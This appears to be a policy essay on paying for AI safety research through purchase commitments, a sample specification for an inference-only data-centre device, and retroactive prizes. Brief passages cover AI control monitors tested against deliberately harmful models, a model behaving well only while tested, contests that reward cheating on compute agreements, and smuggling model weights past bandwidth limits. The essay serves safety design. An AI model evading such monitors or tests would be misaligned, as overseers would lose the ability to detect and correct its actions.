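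By October 2026, Frontier's *Progress* listed contracts worth $679 million for about 1.84 million tons of carbon removal, or roughly $370 a ton on average. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5%. Many contracts are recent, so the low share isn't a sign of failure, but Frontier warns that some deliveries may never happen.

Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) reports that the carbon removal field has grown from about a dozen companies to hundreds since 2022. Frontier was not the only cause of this growth, because more than 350 other corporate buyers entered the market and several governments passed laws to support demand. Its most useful precedent for AI safety may be in measurement, since it started before any independent registry or protocol existed for permanent carbon removal. Registries have since verified deliveries from all the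 major approaches. A safety funder might be able to start before every test is ready, provided that experts review each contract in the meantime.

The new money brought the total to $1.8 billion. Anthropic is among the buyers, so at least one leading AI company is already familiar with advance market commitments.

### Proposals for AI

Nobody appears to have signed an advance market commitment for an AI safety product. In 2024 a commenter on *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* mentioned a group considering one for AI safety credits, but gave no details.

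OscarD makes the most concrete proposal, suggesting a commitment to buy a set number of devices that would make existing data centres inference-only, meaning their chips could run finished models but not train new ones. OscarD credits the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with the case for converting data centres this way, and Clark's newsletter summarises a list of possible controls that includes similar hardware. Such a device could let companies or governments agree to stop training more powerful models without turning off the services people already use.

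OscarD's other targets include better security for chips and software, and zero-knowledge proofs of what a computer has been doing. These mathematical proofs would let an operator show that a computing job obeyed some rule without revealing the job.

IFP, an American policy institute, wants to develop the same kind of technology but proposes prizes for it. Small prizes would reward well-defined advances, such as working out from a data centre's power use whether it is training a model or running one. In a larger contest, teams would each receive a small cluster of AI chips and sign mock agreements about how to use it. They could win money by cheating without getting caught, or by proving that somebody else had cheated.

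IFP's report also shows why a purchase commitment might not be enough. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions. The invented commitment above supports only $3.6 million of research, so it wouldn't attract anyone who had to buy such a cluster first. This is why IFP wants shared test clusters. By one optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI, so a funder may also have to pay for training specialists before it can expect much competition.

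*Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay posted on LessWrong in May 2026, proposes paying instead for a cheap security measure that reduces the risk of somebody stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Independent superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, would judge how much the measure reduces the risk.

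The goal is sensible, but a forecast is a poor basis for payment. A firm can't test its product against a future panel's opinion, and serious thefts are probably too rare to show whether the panel was right. The essay describes a similar problem at an XPRIZE contest, where the organisers changed the rules partway through, then withheld the grand prize. Several teams had met the objective standard but failed the subjective judging.

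A funder could pay for a product whose performance can be measured, such as a device that limits how much data leaves a building. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the device lets out no more than 50 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 40 days to send them out, or 10 after compressing them to a quarter of their size. Written answers to users take up little space, so most customers might never notice the limit. An outside team could test the device by trying to smuggle out a file as large as the weights.

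Writing rules of this kind takes time and money. The essay cites an estimate from Claude that drafting the plan for the vaccine commitment cost $1 million to $2 million. Even if that is only roughly right, it is small compared with a $1.5 billion fund.

### A sample specification

The terms below are for the inference-only device in the example. All the numbers are invented, and engineers would need to check them.

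One possible design is a device that restricts traffic between servers. Servers that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a server that answers users' questions can often do much of its work alone or in a small group. The device might therefore block large-scale training and leave ordinary use almost unaffected. Some training methods need much less traffic, so the tests have to let attackers use any method.

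| Term | Sample wording | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The device attaches to an existing AI server. It lets the server run finished models and stops it from joining other servers to train a large one. | Payment for vague improvements in security |
| Acceptance test | On 64 servers supplied by the tester, a standard training job runs at no more than 2% of its normal speed. | Claims that rest only on the maker's own tests |
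| Independent attacker | Two outside teams receive the full design, 20 devices, the test servers and 90 days. Each earns $250,000 if it trains at more than 5% of normal speed by any method, or opens a device without leaving a visible trace. Either result fails the product. | Devices that work only when nobody tries to defeat them |
| Performance limit | With the device attached, servers run a fixed set of models at 95% of normal speed or better. Speeds above 100% earn nothing extra. | Devices that make servers useless, and payment for faster AI |
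| Supply | The fund covers up to 20,000 devices. A firm's share of the fund depends on how much of a target of 10,000 a year it promises to supply. | A single firm collecting the fund slowly |
| Price | The buyer pays $300 and the fund adds $1,200. After the fund runs out, the price stays at or below $1,000 for five years. | Useless products, and high prices later |
| Payment trigger | The fund pays after a buyer has paid its part and used the device for 90 days on a server with current AI chips, and an inspector has confirmed both. | Sham sales, and devices on obsolete machines |
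| Disputes | Neither side can change the tests after signing. An independent arbitrator settles disagreements. | A repeat of the XPRIZE dispute |

The fund needs $24 million for the top-ups, plus the cost of the tests. The funder should put this money in an account that it can't use for anything else. In the model by Kremer and colleagues, a basic commitment gives firms no reason to invest if the funder can take the money back for other purposes.

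A maker can't meet this specification by having a more capable AI model. It submits a device, and the tester chooses the servers, the training job and the models that run on the servers. Replacing those models with more capable ones wouldn't slow the training job. The truthful-chatbot contest, by contrast, gives credit for knowledge and reasoning.

Progress in AI could even make the specification harder to meet. The attacking teams could use the latest models to find weaknesses, and better training methods might need less traffic between servers. A device that passed one year might fail the next, so the contract should require a new attack on each new version and specify who pays for repairs if somebody breaks a device that data centres have already installed.

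A maker could still use a strong AI to help design the device. Spillover seems limited, because the device restricts what servers can do and the fund pays nothing for extra speed. Some of the engineering, such as better tamper protection for chips, might make AI services more attractive to customers worried about privacy, but a funder could probably accept that.

### A good product that nobody wants to install

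A buyer's willingness to pay is a useful test of a vaccine's quality because the country that pays also gets the health benefits. With an inference-only device, most of the benefit goes to the rest of the world, while the data centre's owner loses the ability to train models. The owner might therefore refuse even a perfect device, so its refusal would be weak evidence of the device's quality.

A more suitable buyer is someone who gains from the restriction, such as a government preparing for an international agreement or a company that wants to prove to its rivals that it is keeping a promise. IFP expects such demand if AI companies or countries decide to slow the automation of AI research, since each side would want evidence that the others had slowed down. But the technology has to be ready before any agreement is made, and an agreement might never come.

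A funder can reduce this risk by guaranteeing some purchases. In the earlier example, a one-in-five chance of demand cut the firm's maximum research budget to $720,000. Suppose the funder agrees to buy the first 5,000 working devices regardless of demand. That guarantee is worth 0.3 × 5,000 × $600, or $900,000, to the firm in advance. The other 15,000 devices still depend on demand and add $540,000. The maximum research budget doubles to $1.44 million, but the funder has committed to paying $7.5 million for devices that may sit unused in a test centre. IFP's proposal for a pilot data centre with full verification would give some of them a use.

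Buyers don't spend their own money on the guaranteed devices, so the funder has to rely more on the acceptance test and the outside attackers to find flaws. OscarD's alternative, a prize for a working prototype that meets set standards of cost and quality, avoids paying for unwanted stock. But it leaves the funder with a prototype and no factory, which would be a serious weakness if an agreement needed thousands of devices within months.

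### Why alignment methods are harder to buy

The sample specification is possible because engineers can measure training speed and attackers can try to raise it. Nobody can yet write similar terms for an alignment method. A requirement that a model "never deceives its users" needs a test for deception, and a model might behave well only while being tested. OscarD therefore turns to expert panels, including for a possible grand prize for solving the whole problem.

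A commitment with weak terms would be worse than none, because the funder would have to pay for any product that met them. If the funder paid for each customer who adopted an "aligned" model, the best-selling model with a passable alignment score could take most of the money. Requiring customers to pay part of the price wouldn't prevent this, since they would pay for the model's intelligence.

AI control, which tries to keep an AI system from doing damage even if its goals are wrong, is somewhat easier to specify. OscarD suggests a contest in which entrants use a weak model to build a supervisor that catches a stronger model's harmful actions with a stated reliability and within a stated computing budget. A purchase commitment could use similar terms if the funder supplied both models, set a limit on false alarms, and let outsiders train new harmful versions of the stronger model. The funder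 would still be buying protection only against known kinds of misbehaviour, and the supervisor might fail on a later model.

Alignment methods also differ from the inference-only device in their commercial value. For example, companies quickly built reinforcement learning from human feedback into commercial products. In the earlier condition, π was already larger than R. A commitment to buy such a method would have paid companies for something they had good reason to develop anyway, and might have helped them develop more capable products sooner.

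### When developers buy safety themselves

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers a way to think about which safety products need a funder. In its model, one company provides an AI system to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the same chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses money or reputation, so it will pay to make such mistakes less frequent.

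Suppose that doubling the amount of safety training data, n, halves the cost of accidents. Let b measure how expensive accidents are, A how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, and λ the price of each piece of data. The firm then chooses n to make Ab/n + λn as small as possible, which gives

n = √(Ab/λ)

If accidents become four times as expensive, the firm buys twice as much safety data. If b is zero because the harm falls entirely on outsiders who can't sue, complain or take their business elsewhere, it buys none.

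Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because each wants lower costs than its rivals. The company that supplies the model may spend too little. Its safety work helps every customer, but it keeps only part of the gain when it negotiates fees. In one version of the model, a supplier that captures half the gain collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. (This assumes that customers pay by subscription and also do some safety training of their own, and that the supplier's data becomes useful to them only in proportion to the square root of its amount.)

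Customers could in principle pool their money to pay the supplier for more, perhaps through a commitment of their own. A charity has less reason to pay, since the customers would get much of the benefit. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, where the largest losses might fall on people who never used the product. It also assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful, so it is of little use for analysing a device that stops a data centre from training models. A developer would be unlikely to buy such a device to please its customers.

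Companies want some kinds of verification hardware but not others. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, point out that data centre operators want to prove that customers' work is confidential and unaltered, and that customers want to know they are getting the model they paid for. They compare today's market to the one for used cars before odometers, when buyers couldn't easily tell how far a car had travelled. By contrast, IFP considers verification for agreements between rivals too far from commercial use for industry to develop it alone.

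Both can be right, because the same chip might serve either purpose. Nvidia already sells chips with a system for keeping customers' work confidential, and IFP lists stronger versions of that system among the technologies it wants. If a commitment asked only for "secure AI chips", Nvidia could collect money for its next ordinary product, much as the vaccine fund went mostly to two companies whose vaccines were already in late trials. The funder would do better to let customers pay for privacy and reserve the top-up for features customers have no reason to want, such as resistance to tampering by the data centre's owner.

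## Paying after the fact, when effects on capability can be seen

A purchase commitment needs a specification, and nobody can yet write a good one for an alignment method. A funder can avoid that problem by waiting until the method exists and then deciding what it was worth. Waiting also helps with spillover, where a real safety result also makes AI systems more capable. Tests during a contest catch some spillover, but the people who devise a method often can't predict how others will use it.

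### Was training from human feedback safety research?

The best-known dispute about spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that when researchers train a language model on preferences about summaries, answers and computer code, and call those preferences human values, they may simply be making the model more intelligent. Search engines, recommender systems and translation software also learn from people's choices, with the aim of improving the product. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest modelling moral considerations and lasting goods such as knowledge and friendship instead, which should improve general capability less.

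Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center, defended it in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that the simplest plausible way to align a model is to have people judge its actions and train it towards the ones they rate highly. He expected this to run into problems once people could no longer judge the actions well. But many of the proposed fixes also require a model to learn from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought that was impractical. In his view, someone had to show that the basic version worked before anyone could build the better ones. He also thinks the method did little to speed up AI, partly because training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well.

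That last point both helps and weakens his case. If imitation would have given companies nearly the same product, it would presumably have improved behaviour nearly as much, so human feedback deserves less credit for safety as well as less blame. That leaves his claim about later methods. Judges today can check whether safety researchers built on human feedback, which judges in 2020 could only have guessed.

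### Measuring both effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to show that a method improves the balance between safety and capability. This requires measuring the method's effect on a safety metric, such as resistance to attack, and on things that correlate with general capability, such as image recognition accuracy or video game scores.

The balance between safety and capability gains is sometimes described as a ratio, which is fine as a figure of speech but would make a bad payment rule. Suppose one method adds 10 points of safety and 4 of capability, for a ratio of 2.5, and another adds 1 point of safety and 0.1 of capability, for a ratio of 10. The rule would favor the second method, even though it barely improves safety. A funder does better to consider the size of each gain separately.

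More seriously, the test can miss a method's contribution to capability, as it could have with human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with this method, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training also lowered scores on several standard tests of reading and translation, and the researchers had to adjust it to limit the losses. Anyone who had checked for spillover with those tests would have found a small loss of capability, but OpenAI used the method to build ChatGPT later that year.

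The tests correctly showed that the model had become slightly worse at the tasks they contained. It had also become far easier to use, but no standard test measured that. An organiser can add new tests only for effects that somebody has already thought of.

### What waiting reveals, and what it costs

A few years after publication, judges can see whether the method still works on newer models, who uses it, and what other researchers have built on it. They can also see failures that nobody reported at the time.

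Companies readily adopt safety methods that also improve their products, so a prize panel that counts every user as proof of safety value will tend to favour the methods with the most capability spillover. A developer's continued use of a method that makes its model slower or more expensive is better evidence of safety value.

Researchers bear the cost of waiting. Suppose a project takes $20,000 worth of a researcher's time, and she hopes for a prize of $100,000 in three years. She thinks the work has a 40% chance of turning out well and, if it does, a 60% chance of being recognised by a panel. The prize is then worth $24,000 to her, so the project looks worthwhile. If she thinks the fund has only a 70% chance of still being there to pay, the value falls to $16,800 and she does something else. If she also wants a 15% annual return for waiting, the prize has to rise to about $181,000 before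 she will start.

OscarD's financial argument for prizes is that a funder with fast-growing investments gains by paying later. A reader of OscarD's essay points out that this is true only if the funder expects higher returns than the researcher does. If both can double their money in a year, the researcher values £1 million today as much as £2 million next year, so the funder saves nothing by waiting.

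### The AI Alignment Prize

The AI Alignment Prize had trouble with these expectations. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran it with money from Christiano and awarded prizes for finished writing on alignment without specifying its contents in advance. LessWrong, the forum that hosted it, lists the results.

| Round | Entries | Winners | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2017 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
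| To March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano explained in *From Announcement* that the prize began so well that the organisers raised the first payout from a planned $5,000 to $15,000. Participation then collapsed, even though the average payment per entry rose from $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last. If people had been responding mainly to their chance of winning money, entries should have recovered.

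The organisers ended the prize in early 2019. In Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, they wrote that it had stimulated a lot of good work but wasn't worth continuing in that form. In the comments, one of them added that the prize offered little money or prestige and that its novelty had worn off. He had also suggested stopping because a project that isn't growing is no fun to run. He thought ten times the money might have helped, but expected it to attract mostly bad entries. He still considered prizes a good use of money, and said they mainly took time.

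Another explanation from readers was that the winners' work looked so polished that less experienced people gave up. Several readers also felt the money was going to researchers who would have done the work anyway. But Vanessa Kosoy, who won $7,500 in the third round according to Mowshowitz and Slepnev, said she probably wouldn't have written her essay without the prize, or would have written it much later. Another winner had developed an idea in spare time, perhaps five to ten hours a week, alongside research on designing molecules.

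It seems better to pay for good results, and accept that some of the money changes nothing at first, than to pay only for work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Nobody can check whether work would have happened anyway, and every winner would have a reason to claim that theirs wouldn't have. One reader defended the early payments by arguing that paying established researchers for work they would have done anyway wastes money in the short run, but that after a year or more, others may notice a steady source of income and train themselves to compete for it. That works only if the funder commits to several years of prizes, which the same reader called expensive "in terms of both money and trust". The AI Alignment Prize lasted a little over a year. When the organisers announced its end, one person who had missed the last deadline was planning to enter the next round.

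The prize also did little about spillover, because the judges decided within months and a theoretical essay can take years to influence what anybody builds.

### The Corrigibility Research Fund

The newer Corrigibility Research Fund has more money and the same difficulty about time. It supports work on corrigibility, the disposition of an AI system to let people correct it, redirect it or shut it down. Max Harms, a longtime alignment researcher, manages the fund alone and without pay. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), he promised at least $200,000 for the year, about half in grants and half in prizes for finished work. Prizes require no application, and good work can win more than once, possibly in later years.

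Harms gave out $27,000 in July 2026. At the end of September he announced another $48,000 and named the winners from both rounds, about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams. Of the awards he describes at the start of his list, the largest was $14,000 to Rubi Hudson for a way of constructing goals that accept updates. Harms (2026) writes in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* that none of the past year's publications was a huge leap, but Hudson's was perhaps the clearest advance.

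He said the awards were more ad hoc than he wanted and reflected "only my single perspective", and that readers shouldn't take the exact sums too seriously. He passed over some of the field's most important thinkers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano and Wei Dai, because a modest budget would do more for people who were less established and clearly active.

The fund's rules exclude work that can be expected to speed up AI capabilities noticeably. Harms explains why in *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*. He knows that safety work varies in how much it advances capability. He thinks safety researchers should worry about this effect more than they do, whereas another researcher concludes that it needn't rule a project out. He is even wary of research that a company such as Anthropic would be eager to hire someone to do.

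This is a forecast, like any grant-maker's. A retroactive prize could replace it with a record of what happened, but Harms concentrates on recent work, and Hudson's paper was less than a year old when it won. Harms intends to reward earlier years' work again, which would help, but he says he can't guarantee the money.

In *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, Harms also worries that the most promising people he supports may go on to work at Anthropic or otherwise contribute to capability. No test of a method would detect this kind of spillover. Judges looking back could find out where a researcher went, but they shouldn't mark down a good result because of its author's next job.

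### Scoring safety and capability separately

A larger panel with more time could improve on both of these prizes. The procedure below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

The panel considers work that is at least three years old. Anybody can nominate a result or send evidence for or against it. One group of judges then scores the result's safety value from 0 to 4. A different group uses the same record to score its effect on capability from 0 to 4, without seeing the first group's scores. The groups are separate because people who admire a method may play down its side effects.

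| Part of the record | Evidence of safety value | Evidence of an effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat tests on newer models | The method still works when outsiders try to defeat it | General test scores rise when developers apply it |
| Use by companies | A developer keeps it although it costs speed or money | Product teams use it where safety isn't a concern |
| Later research | Other safety methods depend on it | Work on reasoning, coding or planning starts from it |
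| Rival work at the time | Nobody else was close to the same safety result | Nobody else was close to the same capability gain |

The rules could tie capability scores to time, so that judges all estimate the same quantity even though they will disagree about its size. A score of 1 would mean that the result brought some advance forward by a few weeks, and a score of 4 by a year or more.

If V is the full prize, s the safety score and c the capability score, the payment could be

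payment = V × (s/4) × (1 − c/4)

A result with no safety value earns nothing, even if it doesn't advance capability at all. One with a large safety value and a slight effect on capability loses only a quarter of the money, which fits the earlier conclusion that a funder can tolerate some capability as a by-product. With V at $100,000, a judge persuaded by Christiano's account of human feedback might score that work 3 for safety and 1 for capability, for a payment of $56,250. A judge whose view is closer to Hendrycks and Mazeika's might score it 2 and 3, for a payment of $12,500. The formula doesn't settle which judge is right, but most of the difference comes from the capability score, so the panel would know to collect evidence about the work's effect on capability.

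Some harms fit neither score. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann argue that alignment methods can equally serve censorship and manipulation, in a paper that won an award at a leading machine learning conference in 2026 (LMU Munich, *ICML 2026*, 2026). Their examples include Chinese companies that filter political content. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the objection that safety work can create false confidence and lead companies to release models too early. A panel should be able to refuse payment for such reasons, provided it explains the refusal in writing.

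Judges with a financial stake in AI capability need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than funders might expect. Harms gives no money to himself, his family or anyone at his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, however good their work is. That rule is right for a single judge, because nobody else could take over the decision. On a panel of a dozen, members can step aside when the work comes from their own institutions, recent co-authors or people they have funded, so good work stays eligible. But a judge who owns shares in an AI company gains when models become more capable, and may sincerely believe that the added capability is harmless. Such people often know best how a method was used, so they could give evidence to the panel without voting.

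Researchers should also be able to win a retroactive prize without publishing everything. Most candidates will already be public, but a careful researcher may have kept a result private because it would have helped companies build stronger models, and a prize open only to published work would penalise that decision. The panel could let researchers submit such work in confidence, or publish the safety finding and leave out the part that raises capability. It would then have less evidence that the method works, since few outsiders will have tried to break it, and should probably pay less until more of them have.

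The panel should publish its reasons in nearly every case. The Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that pays its reviewers, publishes a review summary with every paper. A prize panel could publish a similar summary with both scores and the range of marks behind them, leaving out any details that would show readers how to make a model more capable.

### Hindsight and prestige

Knowing how things turned out can mislead judges as well as inform them. Once a method is widely used, its success and its side effects seem to have been predictable. A panel judging what a researcher should have foreseen in 2017 will find it hard to ignore what happened in 2022.

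The procedure pays for actual effects, so the judges don't have to work out what a researcher was thinking. This is harsh on a researcher whose work had consequences that nobody could have predicted, and it makes the prize riskier to work for, but it gives people a reason to look for spillover before they publish. The judges still have to guess what would have happened without the work, and they must use the same guess for both scores. Otherwise they could credit a method with a safety gain while excusing its capability effect as something that was coming anyway.

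Judging late also favours work that people remember. A sound method that no company tried leaves little evidence of its value, and a failed experiment that saved others a year of effort leaves even less. Open nominations help a little, especially if the panel pays a small fee to anyone who nominates a winner it hadn't considered.

Prestige is harder to deal with because a prize needs some of it. The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize thought they had too little prestige to offer, while readers said the winners' prestige had put them off. Hiding authors' names, as some journals do, won't work for a paper that everyone in the field has read. Harms notes that who the applicants are is often more informative than what their applications say, but that judging them this way steers money towards people who are already known.

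One reader of the AI Alignment Prize announcement proposed two separate prizes. The first, a conventional award, would raise the field's standing. The second would run continuously, pay as soon as a piece of work met the judges' standard, and deduct any salary or grant the recipient had already received for it. The deduction would direct more money to people without funding, but it would also give salaried researchers less reason to take part. Harms's decision to leave out famous names has much the same effect with less paperwork, but it depends on one person's judgment of who is famous.

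### Shared assumptions and a prize for solving alignment

OscarD suggests a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment. The prize would have no technical specification and would pay out only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed, with high certainty, that somebody had solved the problem. OscarD isn't convinced that this is the best use of the money, since progress will probably come in many small steps.

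Requiring many judges to agree protects the fund better when the judges think differently from one another. Suppose nine judges examine a proposal that doesn't work, and each has a 30% chance of being fooled. If their mistakes are independent and the prize requires seven votes, the fund pays wrongly about 0.4% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the proposal relies on a mistake the whole field makes. In that case all nine judges vote for it, so the overall risk of paying wrongly is at least 20%, even if the prize requires all nine votes.

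Small prizes have the same weakness at lower stakes. Harms had Claude give a second opinion on 93 grant applications, and when they disagreed about whether an application was promising, he usually came round to Claude's view. But Claude was following a draft of his guidelines, so it could catch his oversights but not the errors in his approach. Harms has also changed his mind about what a corrigible AI system should do if the person in charge of it dies. He once wrote that it should shut down, but in *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?* (2026) he now thinks it should stop acting and stay able to listen. Researchers who spend years on work that suits a judge's published opinions may find that the judge no longer holds those opinions.

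A panel can recruit people who disagree with one another, and the fund's rules already welcome work on the drawbacks of corrigibility. In 2023 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest for the best challenges to its own views on AI. Several readers were surprised that the winning essays were more sceptical of the risks than the judges were. An organiser replied in the comments on *Announcing the Winners* that the judges hadn't changed their minds very much, and that other staff might have chosen differently. So judges can reward arguments they don't accept, if the rules call for it. A panel for safety results should include machine learning researchers from outside the safety field. They are more likely to question what safety researchers take for granted, and their presence would make the verdict more credible to their colleagues.

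Another reader of OscarD's essay proposes spreading the decision over time. For each of ten years, ten successive juries would each award $10 million to whoever had done most that year to make things go well. The first jury would decide one year later and the last ten years later, for a total of 100 awards and $1 billion. A jury that met soon after the arrival of human feedback might have rewarded it generously, and later juries could have given their money to something else once they saw what companies did with it. They couldn't recover what earlier juries had paid, but no single year's assumptions would decide more than a tenth of the total for any year's work. The last payments would come 20 years after the start, so researchers would need to trust the fund to survive that long. OscarD expects that advanced AI could do much of the judging by then, which would ease the shortage of time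 that the organisers of the AI Alignment Prize faced.

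## When entrants use AI to do the research

Even a patient judging panel with good records pays whoever produced the result, and that may be the entrant with the strongest AI. A prize can therefore reward capability through the research-tool route even when the result concerns only safety. Testing the winning theorem or training method won't reveal this, because the entry itself may have no flaws.

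### How much research AI can do

Mathematics has the clearest record of AI doing research. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the past six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models that outsiders didn't have. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for that proof since 2000.

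AI is solving less famous problems in large numbers. In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it gave its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000.

AI research itself is harder to count. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the figure for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the agents' ability may not have doubled.

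Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. Over a nine-month contest, that would be two and a half doublings, so entrants could finish with tools that handle tasks nearly six times as long as at the start. Some might sensibly wait until the last month to do the work.

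### Two experiments on scored alignment problems

A safety prize would more likely reward a training method than a theorem, and Anthropic researchers have tested agents on that kind of work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. People may face the same problem with AI systems more capable than themselves. The metric was the "performance gap recovered":

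PGR = (method's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is what the strong model scores after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. The agents reached 0.97 on a test of which chat replies people prefer, after working for five days (800 hours combined) at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

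The comparison probably overstates the agents' advantage, since the two people were tuning existing methods and had far fewer hours. A bigger concern for a funder is that the agents' results did not reliably carry over to new settings. Their best method worked on mathematics and coding data, but a second idea worked only on mathematics. A third had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, but when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was only half a point, which is within the noise. The team suspects that it adapted the idea badly. Whatever the reason, a prize based on the original score would have been paid before this test.

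Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each benchmark, they measured how far a method moved the model from its untrained score toward a perfect score, as a fraction of that gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of three to five such fractions. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark therefore scores 0 overall, even if it closes 0.9 of the gap on two others and its ordinary average is 0.6.

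The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't claim the comparison was fair. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

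Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them either. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people were still pivotal in forming ideas when the task was to create a benchmark. The two results are compatible, because Chen and colleagues had already chosen the benchmarks and their agents only had to raise the scores. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on problems without such a score, people may approve an agent's mistakes because they can't recognise them.

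### Does it matter who wins?

A funder who only wants a problem solved has little reason to care whether an AI did the research. A sound method protects people just as well if an AI found it, and an AI may find it years sooner. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) defends the October release on similar grounds. The Association for Human Mathematics had condemned the release, saying that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan, who was self-taught and had sent him pages of strange identities. But Aaronson also wants human understanding to stay at the centre of research, and thinks academics should press AI companies to behave better.

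The opposing view is that such prizes send money and prestige to the companies that build the strongest models, and drive other people away. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) calls an open problem list "a bullseye painted on your field". Anyone can now paste a problem into a leading model, add some encouragement and wait an hour or two. The same concern applies to prize announcements, which also list open problems and offer money for solving them.

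A developer can crowd out other entrants without winning every time. Suppose a researcher has a one-in-ten chance of winning $50,000, which makes entering worth $5,000. If a developer enters and has an 80% chance of winning first, that value falls to about $1,000, too little to justify two weeks of unpaid work. The prize money would matter little to the developer. At list prices, OpenAI's researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 of AI a day in October, so one of them would use up the entire prize in just over two days. Winning would be worth more to the company as advertising than the prize money itself.

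Developers also have a head start. Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI used a model it hadn't yet released to solve ten long-standing problems for under $2,000 each. OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

The first view is right about the value of the result, but it weakens the case for offering a large prize. Prizes spare a funder from guessing who will succeed, but if a model that anyone can rent will do the work, the funder can run it instead. OpenAI's success rate was about 9%, so at $1,000 an attempt, each solved problem would cost about $10,750, including the failed attempts. If a safety problem were equally tractable, spending $1,000 on one attempt before announcing a $100,000 prize would save $9,300 on average. Safety problems may be harder than that, but the test is cheap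 enough to be worth running.

If the public models fail, a prize makes sense again. I would then let entrants use any tool but restrict who can enter, particularly where the prize is also meant to bring new people into the field, as the eliciting latent knowledge prize was.

### Which eligibility rules can an organiser enforce?

Excluding the developers of leading models is mostly enforceable. The organiser needs a winner's legal name and employer to pay the prize, and can publish the list of excluded companies in advance. The rule should also cover contractors and anyone with early access to an unreleased model, because entering through them is the obvious way round it, though these connections are much harder to check. The exclusion also shuts out some of the best safety researchers, who work at those companies. A milder version lets them submit results for publication but ranks and pays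 only outsiders.

An organiser can enforce an equal compute budget for whatever runs on its own machines, as the ARC Prize does with final entries, but research done beforehand is harder to control. Chen and colleagues could control it because their agents worked entirely inside a supplied environment, with 48 hours each and about 30 minutes of training per method on one chip. A contest could copy this by extending the fixed-model rule to the research assistant. Entrants would write instructions for a research agent, and the organiser would run it with the same model and budget for everybody. But an entrant could use a stronger AI to work out the answer beforehand and put it in the instructions. Even if the organiser could prevent that, the winner might be whoever had built the best research agent, which is capability work.

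Organisers can't enforce separate tracks for people with and without AI unless everyone works in a supervised room. Chen and colleagues let their human researchers use AI to search for papers and write up an idea, as long as the idea was their own, but nobody can tell from the finished write-up whether the person or the AI had the idea. If the unaided track pays well and has weaker competition, it will attract people who lie. Tracks based on employer or team size are easier to police, because organisers can check those facts.

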